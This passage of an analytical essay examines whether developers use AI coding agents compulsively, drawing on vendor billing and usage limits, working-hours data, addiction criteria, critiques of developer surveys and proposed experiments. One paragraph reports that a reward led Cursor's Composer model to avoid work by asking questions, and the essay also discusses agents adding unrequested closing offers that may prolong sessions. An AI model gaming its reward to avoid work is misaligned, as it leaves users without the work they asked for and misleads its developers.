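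In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under the new Spec, the model should consider how users might respond if they thought more carefully, but must not treat its prediction as their decision. An agent that knew of Ruth's nine o'clock limit could therefore remind her that the tidy-up can wait, but it should still do the work if she insists.

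Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In earlier tests, OpenAI measured overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those averages cover every kind of behaviour, so a model could score well and still make too many offers. In its March post, OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap, including that training can teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec and that a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

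Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training. According to the company, Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank possible replies, and Anthropic can train later models on both. The company also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always follow the document. For example, a model might learn not to encourage emotional dependence in personal conversations but still propose one more improvement to a programmer working late at night.

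### Intent, selection and accident

Quentin Rousseau's charge that the tools are designed to be addictive is a claim about intent. It is true only if someone at the company wanted people to stay longer and built the product accordingly. Chai meets the first condition, since its researchers openly set out to make conversations longer and bring users back, though they regarded this as making the app more enjoyable.

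A reward can favour behaviour that the company did not intend. Cursor did not want Composer to avoid work by asking questions, but its reward favoured this until the staff noticed. Closing offers could become more common in the same way wherever a company rewards acceptance or approval without counting the user's time. The model could also have copied them from example replies, if no later reward discouraged them.

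The published evidence does not show that any maker of coding agents has deliberately trained them to prolong sessions. The stated aims of Anthropic and OpenAI are some evidence against this, but a company can sincerely oppose compulsive use and still keep whichever version of a product brings more people back. The commercial motive is also unclear, because an extra turn can earn or cost a company money, depending on how it charges. Selection and imitation are both plausible explanations for closing offers, and both may contribute.

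Companies probably already have a saved version of the model from each round of training, and they could use these to test whether unprompted offers come from the example replies or from the reward. Staff could give every version the same finished tasks and count the offers. If the rate is already high after supervised fine-tuning, the example replies are the likely source. If it climbs during reinforcement learning, the reward is probably responsible, and staff could find out which reward signal is causing it by removing one at a time.

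## Usage limits, parallel agents and pressure at work

Subscribers pay for usage allowances that expire, many developers run several agents at once, and some employers reward heavy use. Each of these can keep people working late, even if the agent never offers further work or manipulates them, and even if they are not compulsive users.

### Allowances that expire

Companies that sell coding agents limit how much each subscriber can use them. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes two limits on most paid plans, one that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* describes the same two limits for Plus subscribers, while the more expensive Pro plans have only the weekly one.

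Subscribers lose whatever allowance they have not used by the reset, which gives them a reason to use it up. The strength of that reason depends on both the five-hour limit and the weekly limit. Suppose one full five-hour window uses 12% of Ruth's weekly allowance. At the start of the week she has 100% left and time for ten more windows. If she skips tonight's, she can still use her whole allowance, because the other nine could use 108%. Later in the week she has 60% left and time for only four windows, which could use 48%. Every window she skips now wastes another 12%. The pressure should therefore be strongest shortly before the weekly reset, among people who have used less than they paid for.

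A limit can also end a session. If Ruth's five-hour allowance had run out at 21:50, with the calendar page broken and the next reset at 1am, she would probably have gone to bed. With a reset at 22:15, she might have waited for it. Anthropic advises subscribers to "plan intensive work sessions around your five-hour usage windows". This saves money, but the best time to work may then be when a person should be asleep. If these windows keep people up, prompts should cluster around each reset, except among Anthropic's verified Ultra subscribers, who have no five-hour limit.

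Promotions can shift the timetable further. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled five-hour usage outside peak hours on weekdays. The extra usage did not count towards the weekly limit, so nobody could save it for another day. In London, the doubled hours included every evening but not the afternoon. In California, they began at 11am and covered most of the working day. These terms look more like an attempt to spread demand than to keep people awake. In May, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced doubled five-hour limits for Claude Code and an end to the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers, which removed one reason to move work to the evening.

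### Resets as gifts, rewards and purchases

A reset refills an allowance ahead of schedule. OpenAI used to reset everyone's weekly Codex limit without warning, to celebrate a milestone or after fixing a major bug. According to a forum post, *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex*, users who planned their work carefully objected. Surprise resets favoured people who used their allowance early. Someone who had used all of it got 100% back, whereas someone who had saved 60% for Friday got only 40%.

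On 11 June 2026, OpenAI let eligible Plus and Pro subscribers save a reset for up to 30 days. Subscribers could also invite a friend, and both people received a reset when the friend sent a first message to Codex. Saved resets let people plan, but they also reward running an allowance down. A subscriber can redeem one only when less than 80% of an allowance remains, and it restores whatever is missing. A reset therefore adds 25 percentage points when 75% of the allowance is left and 95 points when 5% is left.

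OpenAI also sells resets, and a subscriber who reaches the weekly limit may see a banner offering one for immediate use. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that the purchase brings the next week's allowance forward instead of adding a separate one, and that the new week begins with the next request. Someone who buys a reset a day before the free one is due gets the new allowance one day sooner. Like a closing offer, the banner appears at a stopping point and gives the user a way to continue, but accepting it costs money.

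Both companies sell credits that let people carry on past a limit. Cohen (2026), in *Beyond rate limits*, explains that OpenAI built its system because users were finding value in Codex and then running into a "hard stop". The company designed credits to take over within the same request. Cohen calls the guiding principle "protecting user momentum" and says "people can work longer" as a result. This is direct evidence that a maker of coding agents deliberately removed a stopping point, though in its billing and not in the model's replies. The design assumes that people who want to continue are benefiting. That is often true, but a billing system cannot distinguish a developer who is close to finishing from one who meant to stop two hours ago.

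### What an extra turn is worth to the seller

Under a flat subscription, an extra turn costs the provider money. Suppose a developer pays $100 a month and makes 400 turns that cost the provider $0.10 each. The provider keeps $60. If the developer makes 500 turns, the provider keeps $50. Under metered pricing at $0.15 a turn, the provider keeps another $5 from the same 100 extra turns.

Retention can reverse the result for flat subscriptions. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and earns the provider $600 in total at 400 turns a month. If the extra turns make people less likely to leave and cancellations fall to 8%, the average subscription lasts 12.5 months and earns $625, even though monthly earnings fall from $60 to $50. The break-even cancellation rate is 50/600, or about 8.3%. If the extra turns instead annoy or tire people so that they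 cancel sooner, the provider earns less each month and for fewer months.

Many plans combine the two kinds of pricing. An extra turn costs the provider money until the subscriber reaches the limit, and can earn money once the subscriber starts paying for credits. Companies do limit the use that costs them money. Anthropic introduced weekly limits on 28 August 2025. According to the notice reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, some people ran Claude in the background day and night, which strained capacity for everyone. A company that wanted the longest possible sessions from every subscriber would not have imposed such a limit.

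The provider's interest in long sessions therefore varies by customer. The provider gains most clearly when usage is billed per request. Employees whose companies pay those bills have little financial reason to stop.

### Several agents at once

A developer who runs one agent spends much of the time waiting, and may use that time to check the clock or make tea. Running more agents fills the gaps. Suppose each agent works for 15 minutes per turn, and the developer needs five minutes to read its report and write the next request. With well-spaced turns, an hour looks like this:

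| Agents | Reports per hour | Minutes spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

In general, if an agent works for *a* minutes and its report takes *h* minutes to deal with, a developer running 1 + *a*/*h* agents never has to wait. A fifth agent in this example would not increase the number of reports, because the developer has no time left to read more.

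Longer turns make results less frequent, but running several agents in parallel makes them frequent again. It also removes most of the natural stopping points. When a lone agent reports, nothing else is running. If three other agents each independently have a 0.75 chance of still working, all three will have finished only 0.25³, or about 1.6%, of the time, so a developer who stops then will almost always leave a job unfinished.

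Some developers now work on several tasks at once. "I used to only do one thing at a time," a participant recalls in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes two researchers who watched people run agents in parallel and revive long-postponed tasks because AI could "handle them" in the background. Willison recognised the effect and called the productivity boost exhausting. *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) reports that Willison can run four agents on four problems but is worn out by about 11 in the morning. Such exhaustion might shorten the working day rather than lengthen it.

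Developers no longer have to interrupt their work when they leave their desks. Since May 2026, they have been able to direct Codex from a phone while it runs on their computer, and since September they have been able to give it cloud tasks that continue while the computer sleeps. This can give people more freedom to move around, but it can also make it harder to stop working. Alon Sabi, a founder, told LeadDev that coding projects had made his bedtime later, but he also goes for walks while he thinks about what the agent should build next.

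### What the data on working hours show

The most quoted figure is vendor data from Multitudes, a company that helps businesses track their engineering work. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that Multitudes assessed more than 500 developers and found 27.2% more merged pull requests and 19.6% more commits (saved sets of code changes) outside normal hours. Output, measured by merged pull requests, therefore rose faster than out-of-hours commits. If all commits had also grown by 27.2%, the out-of-hours share would have fallen, for example from 10% to about 9.4%. The analysis does not show that AI caused either change. Lauren Peate, who runs Multitudes, attributes the longer hours partly to pressure to get more done.

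ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, reports larger increases. In its analysis of 163,638 employees from 2023 to 2025, as described by LeadDev, productive hours rose by 46% on Saturdays and 58% on Sundays. This is also vendor data, and it covers many occupations. A large percentage increase can amount to a few minutes if people previously did little weekend work.

The best independent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Over the same period, active days per developer rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose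 from 7% to 11%.

Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in output. He and his colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit because each added pull request leaves another timestamp, so a developer who always worked for an hour on Sunday but rarely finished anything may only now appear in the record. Most of the extra output evidently came from developers doing more in roughly the same working time. The company placed no limits on tokens, so expiring allowances cannot explain the rise in off-hours work there.

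Commit records from many projects show an even smaller difference. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), 37.2% of commits involving AI code were made outside working hours, against 35.8% of other commits, and there was no consistent difference in weekend work. Because the study compares commits rather than people, the gap might reflect developers using AI more on evening projects they would have worked on anyway.

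Averages like these could hide a small group of people who work far into the night. If 5% of developers added 20 hours a week and the rest added none, the average would rise by only one hour. Commit data also leave out long evenings of prompting that produce nothing worth saving, and may include work an agent did after the person went to bed.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley studied an American technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025 and reported early findings in *Harvard Business Review*. They observed the office two days a week and conducted about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Staff worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to", Counts writes in the university's account. People sent prompts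 over lunch, in meetings and just before leaving their desks, and some found their breaks less refreshing.

The study covered only one company and did not compare it with a similar office that didn't use AI. But the company had not required anyone to use AI, so a formal order cannot explain the longer hours. Sending a prompt on the way out also had a practical purpose, since the agent could work while its user was away. It becomes a problem if the person then keeps checking the result.

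### Targets, leaderboards and fear

Other employers do press staff to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens. The dashboard came down after press reports.

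Such rankings reward activity that may produce very little. Agarwal's team, which includes several JetBrains employees, followed 404 engineers at the software company for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Some of that use went on research and planning, which leave no commits. A person could still climb a leaderboard by running agents overnight, and their prompt log might look compulsive even though they were responding to an incentive.

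Targets may matter less than the tools. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the change in output tied to the target's announcement was only about 10%, and the larger gains followed each developer's own use of AI. But everyone received the target at the same time, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other changes across the company. The target may also have persuaded many developers to start using the tools.

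Fear of losing a job can put pressure on engineers even without a usage target. In a November 2026 essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Srinivasa Desikan describes a junior engineer in San Francisco who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" and worried that the next model might make his job unnecessary. Srinivasa Desikan argues that an engineer's position determines who keeps the hours AI saves, and warns that the best-known accounts come from the top of the profession. The essay draws on personal conversations and more than four million forum posts and comments. These sources can reveal differences between engineers in different positions, but not how many developers work late because of them.

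Many accounts of compulsion come from founders and senior developers who set their own hours. A junior developer who is up just as late might instead be afraid of missing a target and losing their job. If the employer guaranteed the job and dropped the target, that developer should find it easier to stop, but the change would not help a founder who cannot stop.

### What these causes leave unexplained

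Much of the remaining use happens because people do more work when each task takes less time. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes the researcher Nagle's prediction that "we're all going to do more work because it's cheaper". Suppose Ruth used to spend ten hours a month building one feature for her own amusement. If an agent cuts that to two hours per feature and she now finds eight worth building each month, she will spend 16 hours a month. She has not lost control if that is how she wants to spend the time.

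This explains many unpaid projects at night, including the game Sabi made for his family. Ambition explains others. Doug Sims, the Paramount engineer who loses his weekends to coding, told LeadDev that he works normal hours at his day job but feels "compelled to be doing side projects and learning constantly". His employer does not assign those projects, though he may expect them to help his career.

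None of this explains why someone breaks a limit they set for themselves. Work that takes less effort gives Ruth a reason to plan a longer evening, but she had planned to stop at nine. An expiring allowance or a deadline might change her mind. She may also have underestimated how long the repairs would take, but that is a weaker explanation when someone misses the same limit for weeks and could have learned from it.

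Peter Steinberger is the hardest case for these explanations. He had already sold a company and had no employer, yet he described failing to control the habit. Easy, enjoyable work could explain why he wanted to build so much, and running several agents at once could explain why he always had something to check, but neither explains why he failed when he tried to cut down.

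## Measuring compulsive use among developers

Steinberger's failed attempts to cut down would count towards a diagnosis if he had been describing gambling instead of coding. Doctors have no diagnostic criteria for compulsive use of coding agents, so researchers borrow from those for gambling and gaming. Two 2026 surveys asked developers about such signs. Taken at face value, the answers would mean that compulsive use is very common, but many of the questions also pick up enthusiasm and routine use of a good tool.

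### How clinicians diagnose addiction to an activity

A behavioural addiction is an addiction to an activity instead of a drug. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual from 2013, puts gambling disorder in the same chapter as alcohol and drug disorders. Earlier editions had grouped it with problems of impulse control, as *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* recounts. For a diagnosis, the gambling must cause significant distress or impairment, and the person must show at least four of nine signs within a year:

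- betting growing amounts to get the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down
- repeated failure to control, reduce or stop gambling
- frequent thoughts about gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning after a loss to win the money back
- lying to hide how much they gamble
- endangering or losing an important relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling
- relying on other people for money after gambling losses

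The diagnosis does not apply if a manic episode explains the behaviour better. The manual also proposes criteria for internet gaming disorder, which it lists as a condition that needs more research. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* gives the threshold as five of nine signs.

The World Health Organization's ICD-11 fully recognises gaming disorder and defines it more narrowly. The person has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must significantly impair the person's life and normally last at least twelve months, or less if severe. Ronacher's two months of excessive prompting and Ruth's hypothetical month of missed limits would usually be too short, although Ruth's month meets the working definition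 of compulsive use, which sets no minimum duration.

Many questionnaires follow a third approach, the components model of the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In this model, all addictions share six features. The definitions below follow *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), and the examples are invented.

| Component | Meaning | Possible sign in a developer |
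|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour | Planning prompts all through dinner |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | One agent feels dull, so the developer runs four |
| Mood modification | The activity excites, calms or offers escape | Prompting to forget an argument |
| Withdrawal | Stopping feels unpleasant | Irritability on an evening without the agent |
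| Relapse | The old pattern returns after a period of control | Two weeks of stopping at 6pm, then 2am again |
| Conflict | The activity harms the person or their relationships | Missing friends' birthdays to keep prompting |

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues tested whether these features form a single group. They gave two common social media addiction scales to 2,761 pupils in Spain, with an average age of about 15. On both scales, a model with two groups of features fitted the answers better than a model with one. Pupils who scored higher on mood modification, withdrawal, relapse and conflict reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Pupils who scored higher on salience and tolerance showed the opposite pattern and reported higher life satisfaction and self-esteem.

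These are correlations among teenagers, and social media is not a work tool. But if the same holds for developers, a single total score would combine signs of a problem with signs of a satisfying interest. A developer who thinks about agents all day and runs more of them each month could score high without having trouble stopping.

### Enthusiasm and illness

Critics of behavioural addiction research argue that this kind of mistake is common. Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015, *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*) object to a "confirmatory" approach, in which researchers pick an activity, adapt the criteria for drug addiction to it and find people who meet them. They warn that this can produce an unlimited list of new addictions. In one example of this borrowing, Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney (2013, *Argentine tango*) observed a dancer who seemed to meet the criteria for drug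 dependence, then surveyed tango dancers with questions that drew on those criteria.

In *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter definition of behavioural addiction and invited other researchers to revise it. The version in *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* requires that the behaviour is repeated, causes significant harm or distress, impairs the person's functioning, and persists for a significant time without the person reducing it.

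Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues also listed four cases that should not count as addiction:

- an underlying disorder, such as depression, explains the behaviour better
- the harm follows from a wilful choice, as in high-level sport
- the person is intensely involved for a period but suffers no significant impairment or distress
- the behaviour is a way of coping

Under these rules, a founder who knowingly gives up sleep for a product launch is not addicted, and neither is a developer who spends a happy month on a side project. The fourth rule is harder to accept, because a developer who prompts until 3am to escape a low mood, and cannot stop, seems to have a problem whatever the cause.

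Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, objects that under the same exclusions few people would count as addicted to drugs either, since many alcoholics drink to cope, many have other disorders, and nearly all chose their first drink. He agrees, however, that sustained harm, distress and impairment are the key issue. He also says that his model counts someone as addicted only if they have all six components, which very few people do. In his view, published rates are too high because most questionnaires set a lower threshold.

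The choice of threshold can determine whether compulsive use appears rare or common. If half of all developers reported each of the six components, and their answers were independent, about 34% would report at least four components but only 1.6% would report all six. Real symptoms tend to occur together, which would narrow this gap, but it could still be large.

Researchers disagree in the same way about AI. In 2025, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued that people are not becoming "AIholic". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports their objection that there was too little evidence of users suffering negative consequences or impairment. It accepts the danger of treating everyday behaviour as illness but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed. It sorts users' accounts into escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and "epistemic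 rabbit holes", because different kinds of addiction may need different treatment.

Others who favour measuring AI dependence argue that chatbots have features that earlier technology lacked. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, point to personalised responses and emotional validation, and *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* adds constant availability and humanlike conversation. The second paper cites an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults found AI tools more rewarding than money under some conditions. That is weak evidence of addiction, since people also prefer many useful things to a sum of money. The argument for new measures is reasonable, because a person can have a serious problem before any diagnostic manual names it, but it doesn't establish whether the existing scales can detect that problem.

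Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many did not measure what they set out to. More than half used student samples. Researchers had adapted scales designed for social media, smartphones and computers, and one study took seven questions from a scale for addiction to fast food. Another study combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first statement describes a loss of control, but a person could agree with the second because ChatGPT finds information well.

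### A survey of 119 practitioners

The most detailed academic survey of developers on this subject is *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which covers 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. The largest groups were in the United States, Britain, South Africa and Canada. Data scientists made up 29% of the sample, and full-stack developers, who build both the user interface and the systems behind it, made up 22%. Most participants were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the others through professional mailing lists. The researchers screened out people who did not work in software or who gave careless or contradictory answers.

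The questionnaire had 18 questions about use of large language models at work. Five were about dependence, three about overreliance and ten about behaviour related to addiction. Participants answered all but one by choosing a frequency from "never" to "very often". Working engineers, AI researchers and a psychologist helped refine the wording. But the team did not validate the questionnaire statistically or compare its results with clinical interviews, so a high score has no established meaning.

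Some questions closely resemble those on social media scales. One scale that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues tested asks how often people have thought at length about social media or planned their use of it. With a work tool, such thinking and planning may be part of the job, as in the first row below.

| Wording in the survey | Harmless reason to answer "very often" | A question closer to compulsion |
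|---|---|---|
| "spent time thinking about using LLM tools" | Deciding which tasks to delegate is part of the work | How often did such thoughts keep you awake? |
| "felt an increasing urge to use LLMs more" | The tools have improved and can do more | How often did you use them more while wanting to use them less? |
| "spent more time using LLMs in your tasks than you initially intended" | A repair took 40 minutes instead of ten | On how many evenings did you work past a stopping time you had set? |

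De Souza Santos and colleagues counted the first question under dependence, which they regard as mostly harmless, but the other two under addiction.

On each of the five dependence questions, most participants answered "often" or "very often". Most would not put code from a language model into a live product without human review, yet about half often turned to language models before documentation or colleagues. More than half also answered "often" or "very often" on most of the ten addiction questions, including those about spending more time than intended, planning to rely less on the tools but failing to, and feeling restless without them.

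The researchers nevertheless concluded that addiction-related behaviour was marginal, because the written answers rarely described a loss of control. When asked to imagine a day at work without language models, 45 people expected to work more slowly or less efficiently. Another 35 expected little or no effect, including one who would switch to Google and Stack Overflow. Only a few described an emotional reaction, with words such as "annoying" or "draining".

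This inference is weak because neither written question was about stopping. One called for an example of a coding task done with a language model, and the other was about how losing access would affect the person's daily tasks. Someone who prompts until 3am every night could truthfully reply that the work would take longer, without mentioning any difficulty stopping.

The numbers do not contradict each other either. "More than half" of 119 means at least 60 people. Even if none of the 35 who expected little effect felt restless without the tools, the other 84 participants are more than enough to account for the high ratings. The written answers are good evidence about dependence, because they suggest that many people could work without language models, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone had tried and failed to end a session.

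The design of the questions also gives reason to doubt the high ratings. In every frequency question, a higher answer meant more use or more trouble, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests would score high throughout. Respondents gave similar answers to very different questions, which could reflect this tendency or a group with many real problems. A clear majority said that they often "ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted LLMs" to complete their work. This question combines two behaviours, so people who only trusted the tools may have answered "often" without ignoring anyone.

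Developers who honestly report failing to cut down may have failed for reasons other than compulsion. For example, a developer may plan to write more code by hand but give up because a manager wants the feature by Friday. The questionnaire also grouped chat assistants, code completion and agents together, so its results cannot show whether agents are harder to stop using than the other tools.

De Souza Santos and colleagues also compared participants by experience. Mid-career participants reported the most trouble with time and with reducing their use, while newcomers reported slightly more restlessness and irritability. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and only seven participants had less than a year's experience. They describe the study as an exploration of experiences and say it cannot estimate how common any behaviour is. That limit applies to both the high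 ratings and the conclusion that addiction is marginal.

### The Coddy survey

Spektor (2026), in *The AI Coding Addiction Report*, asked more directly about stopping. Coddy, a company that runs a website for learning to code, surveyed 305 developers in July 2026. It recruited them through Prolific and a similar service, CloudResearch Connect, and all of them used AI coding tools at least weekly.

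| What developers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Getting pulled into "just one more loop" | 67% |
| Coding with AI after hours when they had planned to stop | 43% |
| At least three of four signs of compulsive use | 41% |
| Finding it harder to switch off at the end of the day | 39% |
| Delaying or skipping sleep to keep working | 32% |
| Wishing they could cut back | 25% |
| Strain on a friendship or personal relationship | 16% |

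The 43% figure is the most relevant because it concerns a broken intention. All the respondents had joined websites that pay people to take surveys, so they were not a random sample of weekly users. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, but that margin does not cover the bias from recruiting through these websites. The figure also does not distinguish a person who overran once before a deadline from one who does so every night.

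Spektor calls the 41% "Hooked". The four signs include losing track of time and promising oneself one more iteration, which are also common when people are pleasantly absorbed in something. In this group, 60% found work hard to disconnect from, compared with 20% of the others, and 75% credited AI with a raise, promotion or other career reward, compared with 39%. The group may include people who cannot stop, ambitious people who are doing well, and many who are both.

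Coddy has an interest in a striking result. Its report ends by recommending the company's courses to readers who are rethinking their habits, and it asks anyone who shares the findings to link back. The figures could still be accurate, and Coddy also published less alarming ones. For example, 61% said the rewards outweighed the toll, and 66% had set at least one limit on their use. But the company used the word "addiction" in the title without measuring whether anyone met a clinical standard.

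In the body of Coddy's report, 80% of developers said that their AI use had felt more like dependence than an advantage "at least once", but the list of main findings leaves out those last three words. By September, SUN MEDIA's *AI編程工具恐成癮* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, had reported without that qualification that 80% considered their use to have reached the level of dependence. It also reported that 51% of people thought overuse could lead to burnout, whereas Coddy had found that heavy users were 51% more likely than lighter users to report burnout. If 20% of the lighter users had reported burnout, for instance, the rate among heavy users would have been about 30%.

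Of those who used Codex, 62% had coded past when they meant to stop, compared with 40% for Claude Code and 36% for GitHub Copilot. Spektor does not report how many people used each tool. If 50 people had used Codex, the margin of error for its figure would be about 13 points either way. People with longer or more ambitious projects may also prefer certain tools, so the gap does not show that Codex itself is harder to leave. Developers most often named Claude Code, rather than Codex, as the tool they found hardest to put down.

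A further 67% said they would feel uncomfortable if AI tools disappeared tomorrow. Like the developers who declined to work without AI in METR's trial, they may simply value a tool that saves them effort.

### Clinical reports and persistence

Much of the clinical discussion of AI use concerns companionship. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that chatbots sometimes cause harmful compulsive use, especially among young and vulnerable people, and that some users lose human relationships as a result. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes users' grief and anger when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. It compares these reactions to withdrawal but does not treat them as proof of a diagnosable disorder. Losing an artificial partner may have little in common with being unable to stop building software, so neither source supports an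 estimate for developers.

Rousseau's insomnia is closer to the case, but a prescription for sleep medication is not a diagnosis of addiction.

A diagnosis also depends on how long the problem lasts, which a survey from a single month cannot measure. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review of possible behavioural addictions such as gaming, buying and exercise, says the field lacks rigorous studies that follow people over time. It cites one five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary. If coding agents are similar, some of Coddy's respondents may return to normal hours as the novelty fades, as Doug Sims expects, but others may not.

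### What share of developers might be affected

The working definition of compulsive use requires both a broken intention and harm. In the Coddy survey, 43% of respondents reported working past a planned stop and 32% reported losing sleep. The share who reported both could be anywhere from zero, if the two groups did not overlap, to 32%, if everyone who lost sleep had also worked past a planned stop. Requiring a wish to cut back as well lowers the maximum to 25%, the share who expressed one.

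Even that maximum does not establish compulsive use. A person could have given all three answers after missing one planned stop in March, losing one night's sleep in May and wishing in July that the job involved less AI. People may also hide a problem or fail to recognise it, so the true rate could in principle be higher than the answers suggest. Coddy could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many people gave all three answers and how often each thing happened.

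A better questionnaire would still tend to overcount if compulsive use is rare. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 developers use agents compulsively, and that a questionnaire correctly identifies 45 of them but also flags 20% of the other 950. It would flag 235 people, or 23.5%, almost five times the true rate of 5%. Only about one in five of those flagged would actually use agents compulsively. To correct for this, researchers would have to interview some people the questionnaire flagged and some it did not. Commit records cannot replace those interviews because they do not show when a developer meant to stop.

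The evidence supports the claim that some developers use coding agents compulsively. In one online sample of weekly users of AI coding tools, about four in ten said they had kept coding after they had planned to stop. Neither survey gives a defensible estimate of how many developers are addicted or shows that the number is small.

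## Experiments that would separate compulsion from useful work

Surveys can count the developers who work later than they planned, but they cannot establish why. Researchers could learn more by randomly varying one feature of the agent or the evening and checking whether people still work late. The tests proposed below borrow from experiments on phones, games, office work and chatbots.

### Four explanations for a long session

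Suppose Ruth works with a coding agent until midnight. She may be unable to stop (compulsion), or the work may be worth a late night (real usefulness). Her employer may expect it (pressure at work), or she may be enjoying herself so much that she lost track of time (pleasant absorption). Her prompts could look the same in all four cases. The table shows the result to expect from each test if a given explanation accounts for most of the session.

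| Test | Compulsion | Real usefulness | Pressure at work | Pleasant absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove closing offers | Less overrun and regret, with no loss of lasting work | Less lasting work, or users ask for the same work themselves | Little change until the target is met | Little change, because users follow their own ideas |
| Make success more predictable at the same average rate | Less prompting, if uncertainty causes the pull | Little change | Little change | Little change |
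| Delay each result | Less overrun | Fewer turns, but people continue if the work is still worth it | Later nights, because the same work takes longer | Shorter sessions, because waiting breaks the rhythm |
| Ask for a stopping time | Repeated overrun and regret | Overrun when the work justifies it, with little regret | Overrun before deadlines, blamed on the workload | Overrun that a reminder of the time mostly prevents |
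| Remove the project's value | Prompting continues or moves to another project | Prompting stops | Prompting stops once the employer cancels the task | Prompting continues for fun |
| Offer a limit | People choose it, keep it and pay for it | Few people want it | People want shorter hours but cannot use the limit safely | Some people want a reminder, but few want a lock |

More than one explanation can apply to the same evening of coding, and some explanations predict the same behavior. For example, a person who keeps working on a worthless project may be compulsive or may just enjoy it, so researchers would need to compare the results of several tests.

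### Removing closing offers

The agent would write its replies as usual. In a random half of sessions, a program would delete any closing offer before the user saw it. The program would also delete the offer from the agent's record of the conversation, so that later replies could not refer to it. Warnings about defects would stay in both halves, because hiding a known fault could harm the user.

The researchers would keep a copy of each deleted offer and record how often users asked for the same work anyway. Unlike an acceptance rate, this record would show how many extra turns the offers cause.

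If removing offers shortens sessions, the offers may have been manipulative or they may have pointed to valuable work. To tell which, researchers would also ask users the next day how they felt about the session and check what became of the code. If sessions with offers ran, say, 15 minutes longer without producing any more code that people use, and users regretted the extra time, that would suggest compulsion. If the longer sessions left fewer bugs and users were glad they had continued, that would suggest the offers were useful.

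Randomly assigning whole sessions to different versions of the agent would show the effect on one evening. To find out whether people just postpone the work, researchers would have to assign each person to one version for several weeks and measure the total time they spend using it.

### Changing predictability, delay and the size of a turn

To test whether uncertainty keeps people prompting, researchers must vary it without changing how often the agent succeeds. They could do this in a laboratory by preparing the agent's results in advance, so that half of all turns succeed for everyone. One group would wait for each result without a forecast. The other would first see an accurate forecast, which would give a 90% chance of success on half of the turns and a 10% chance on the rest.

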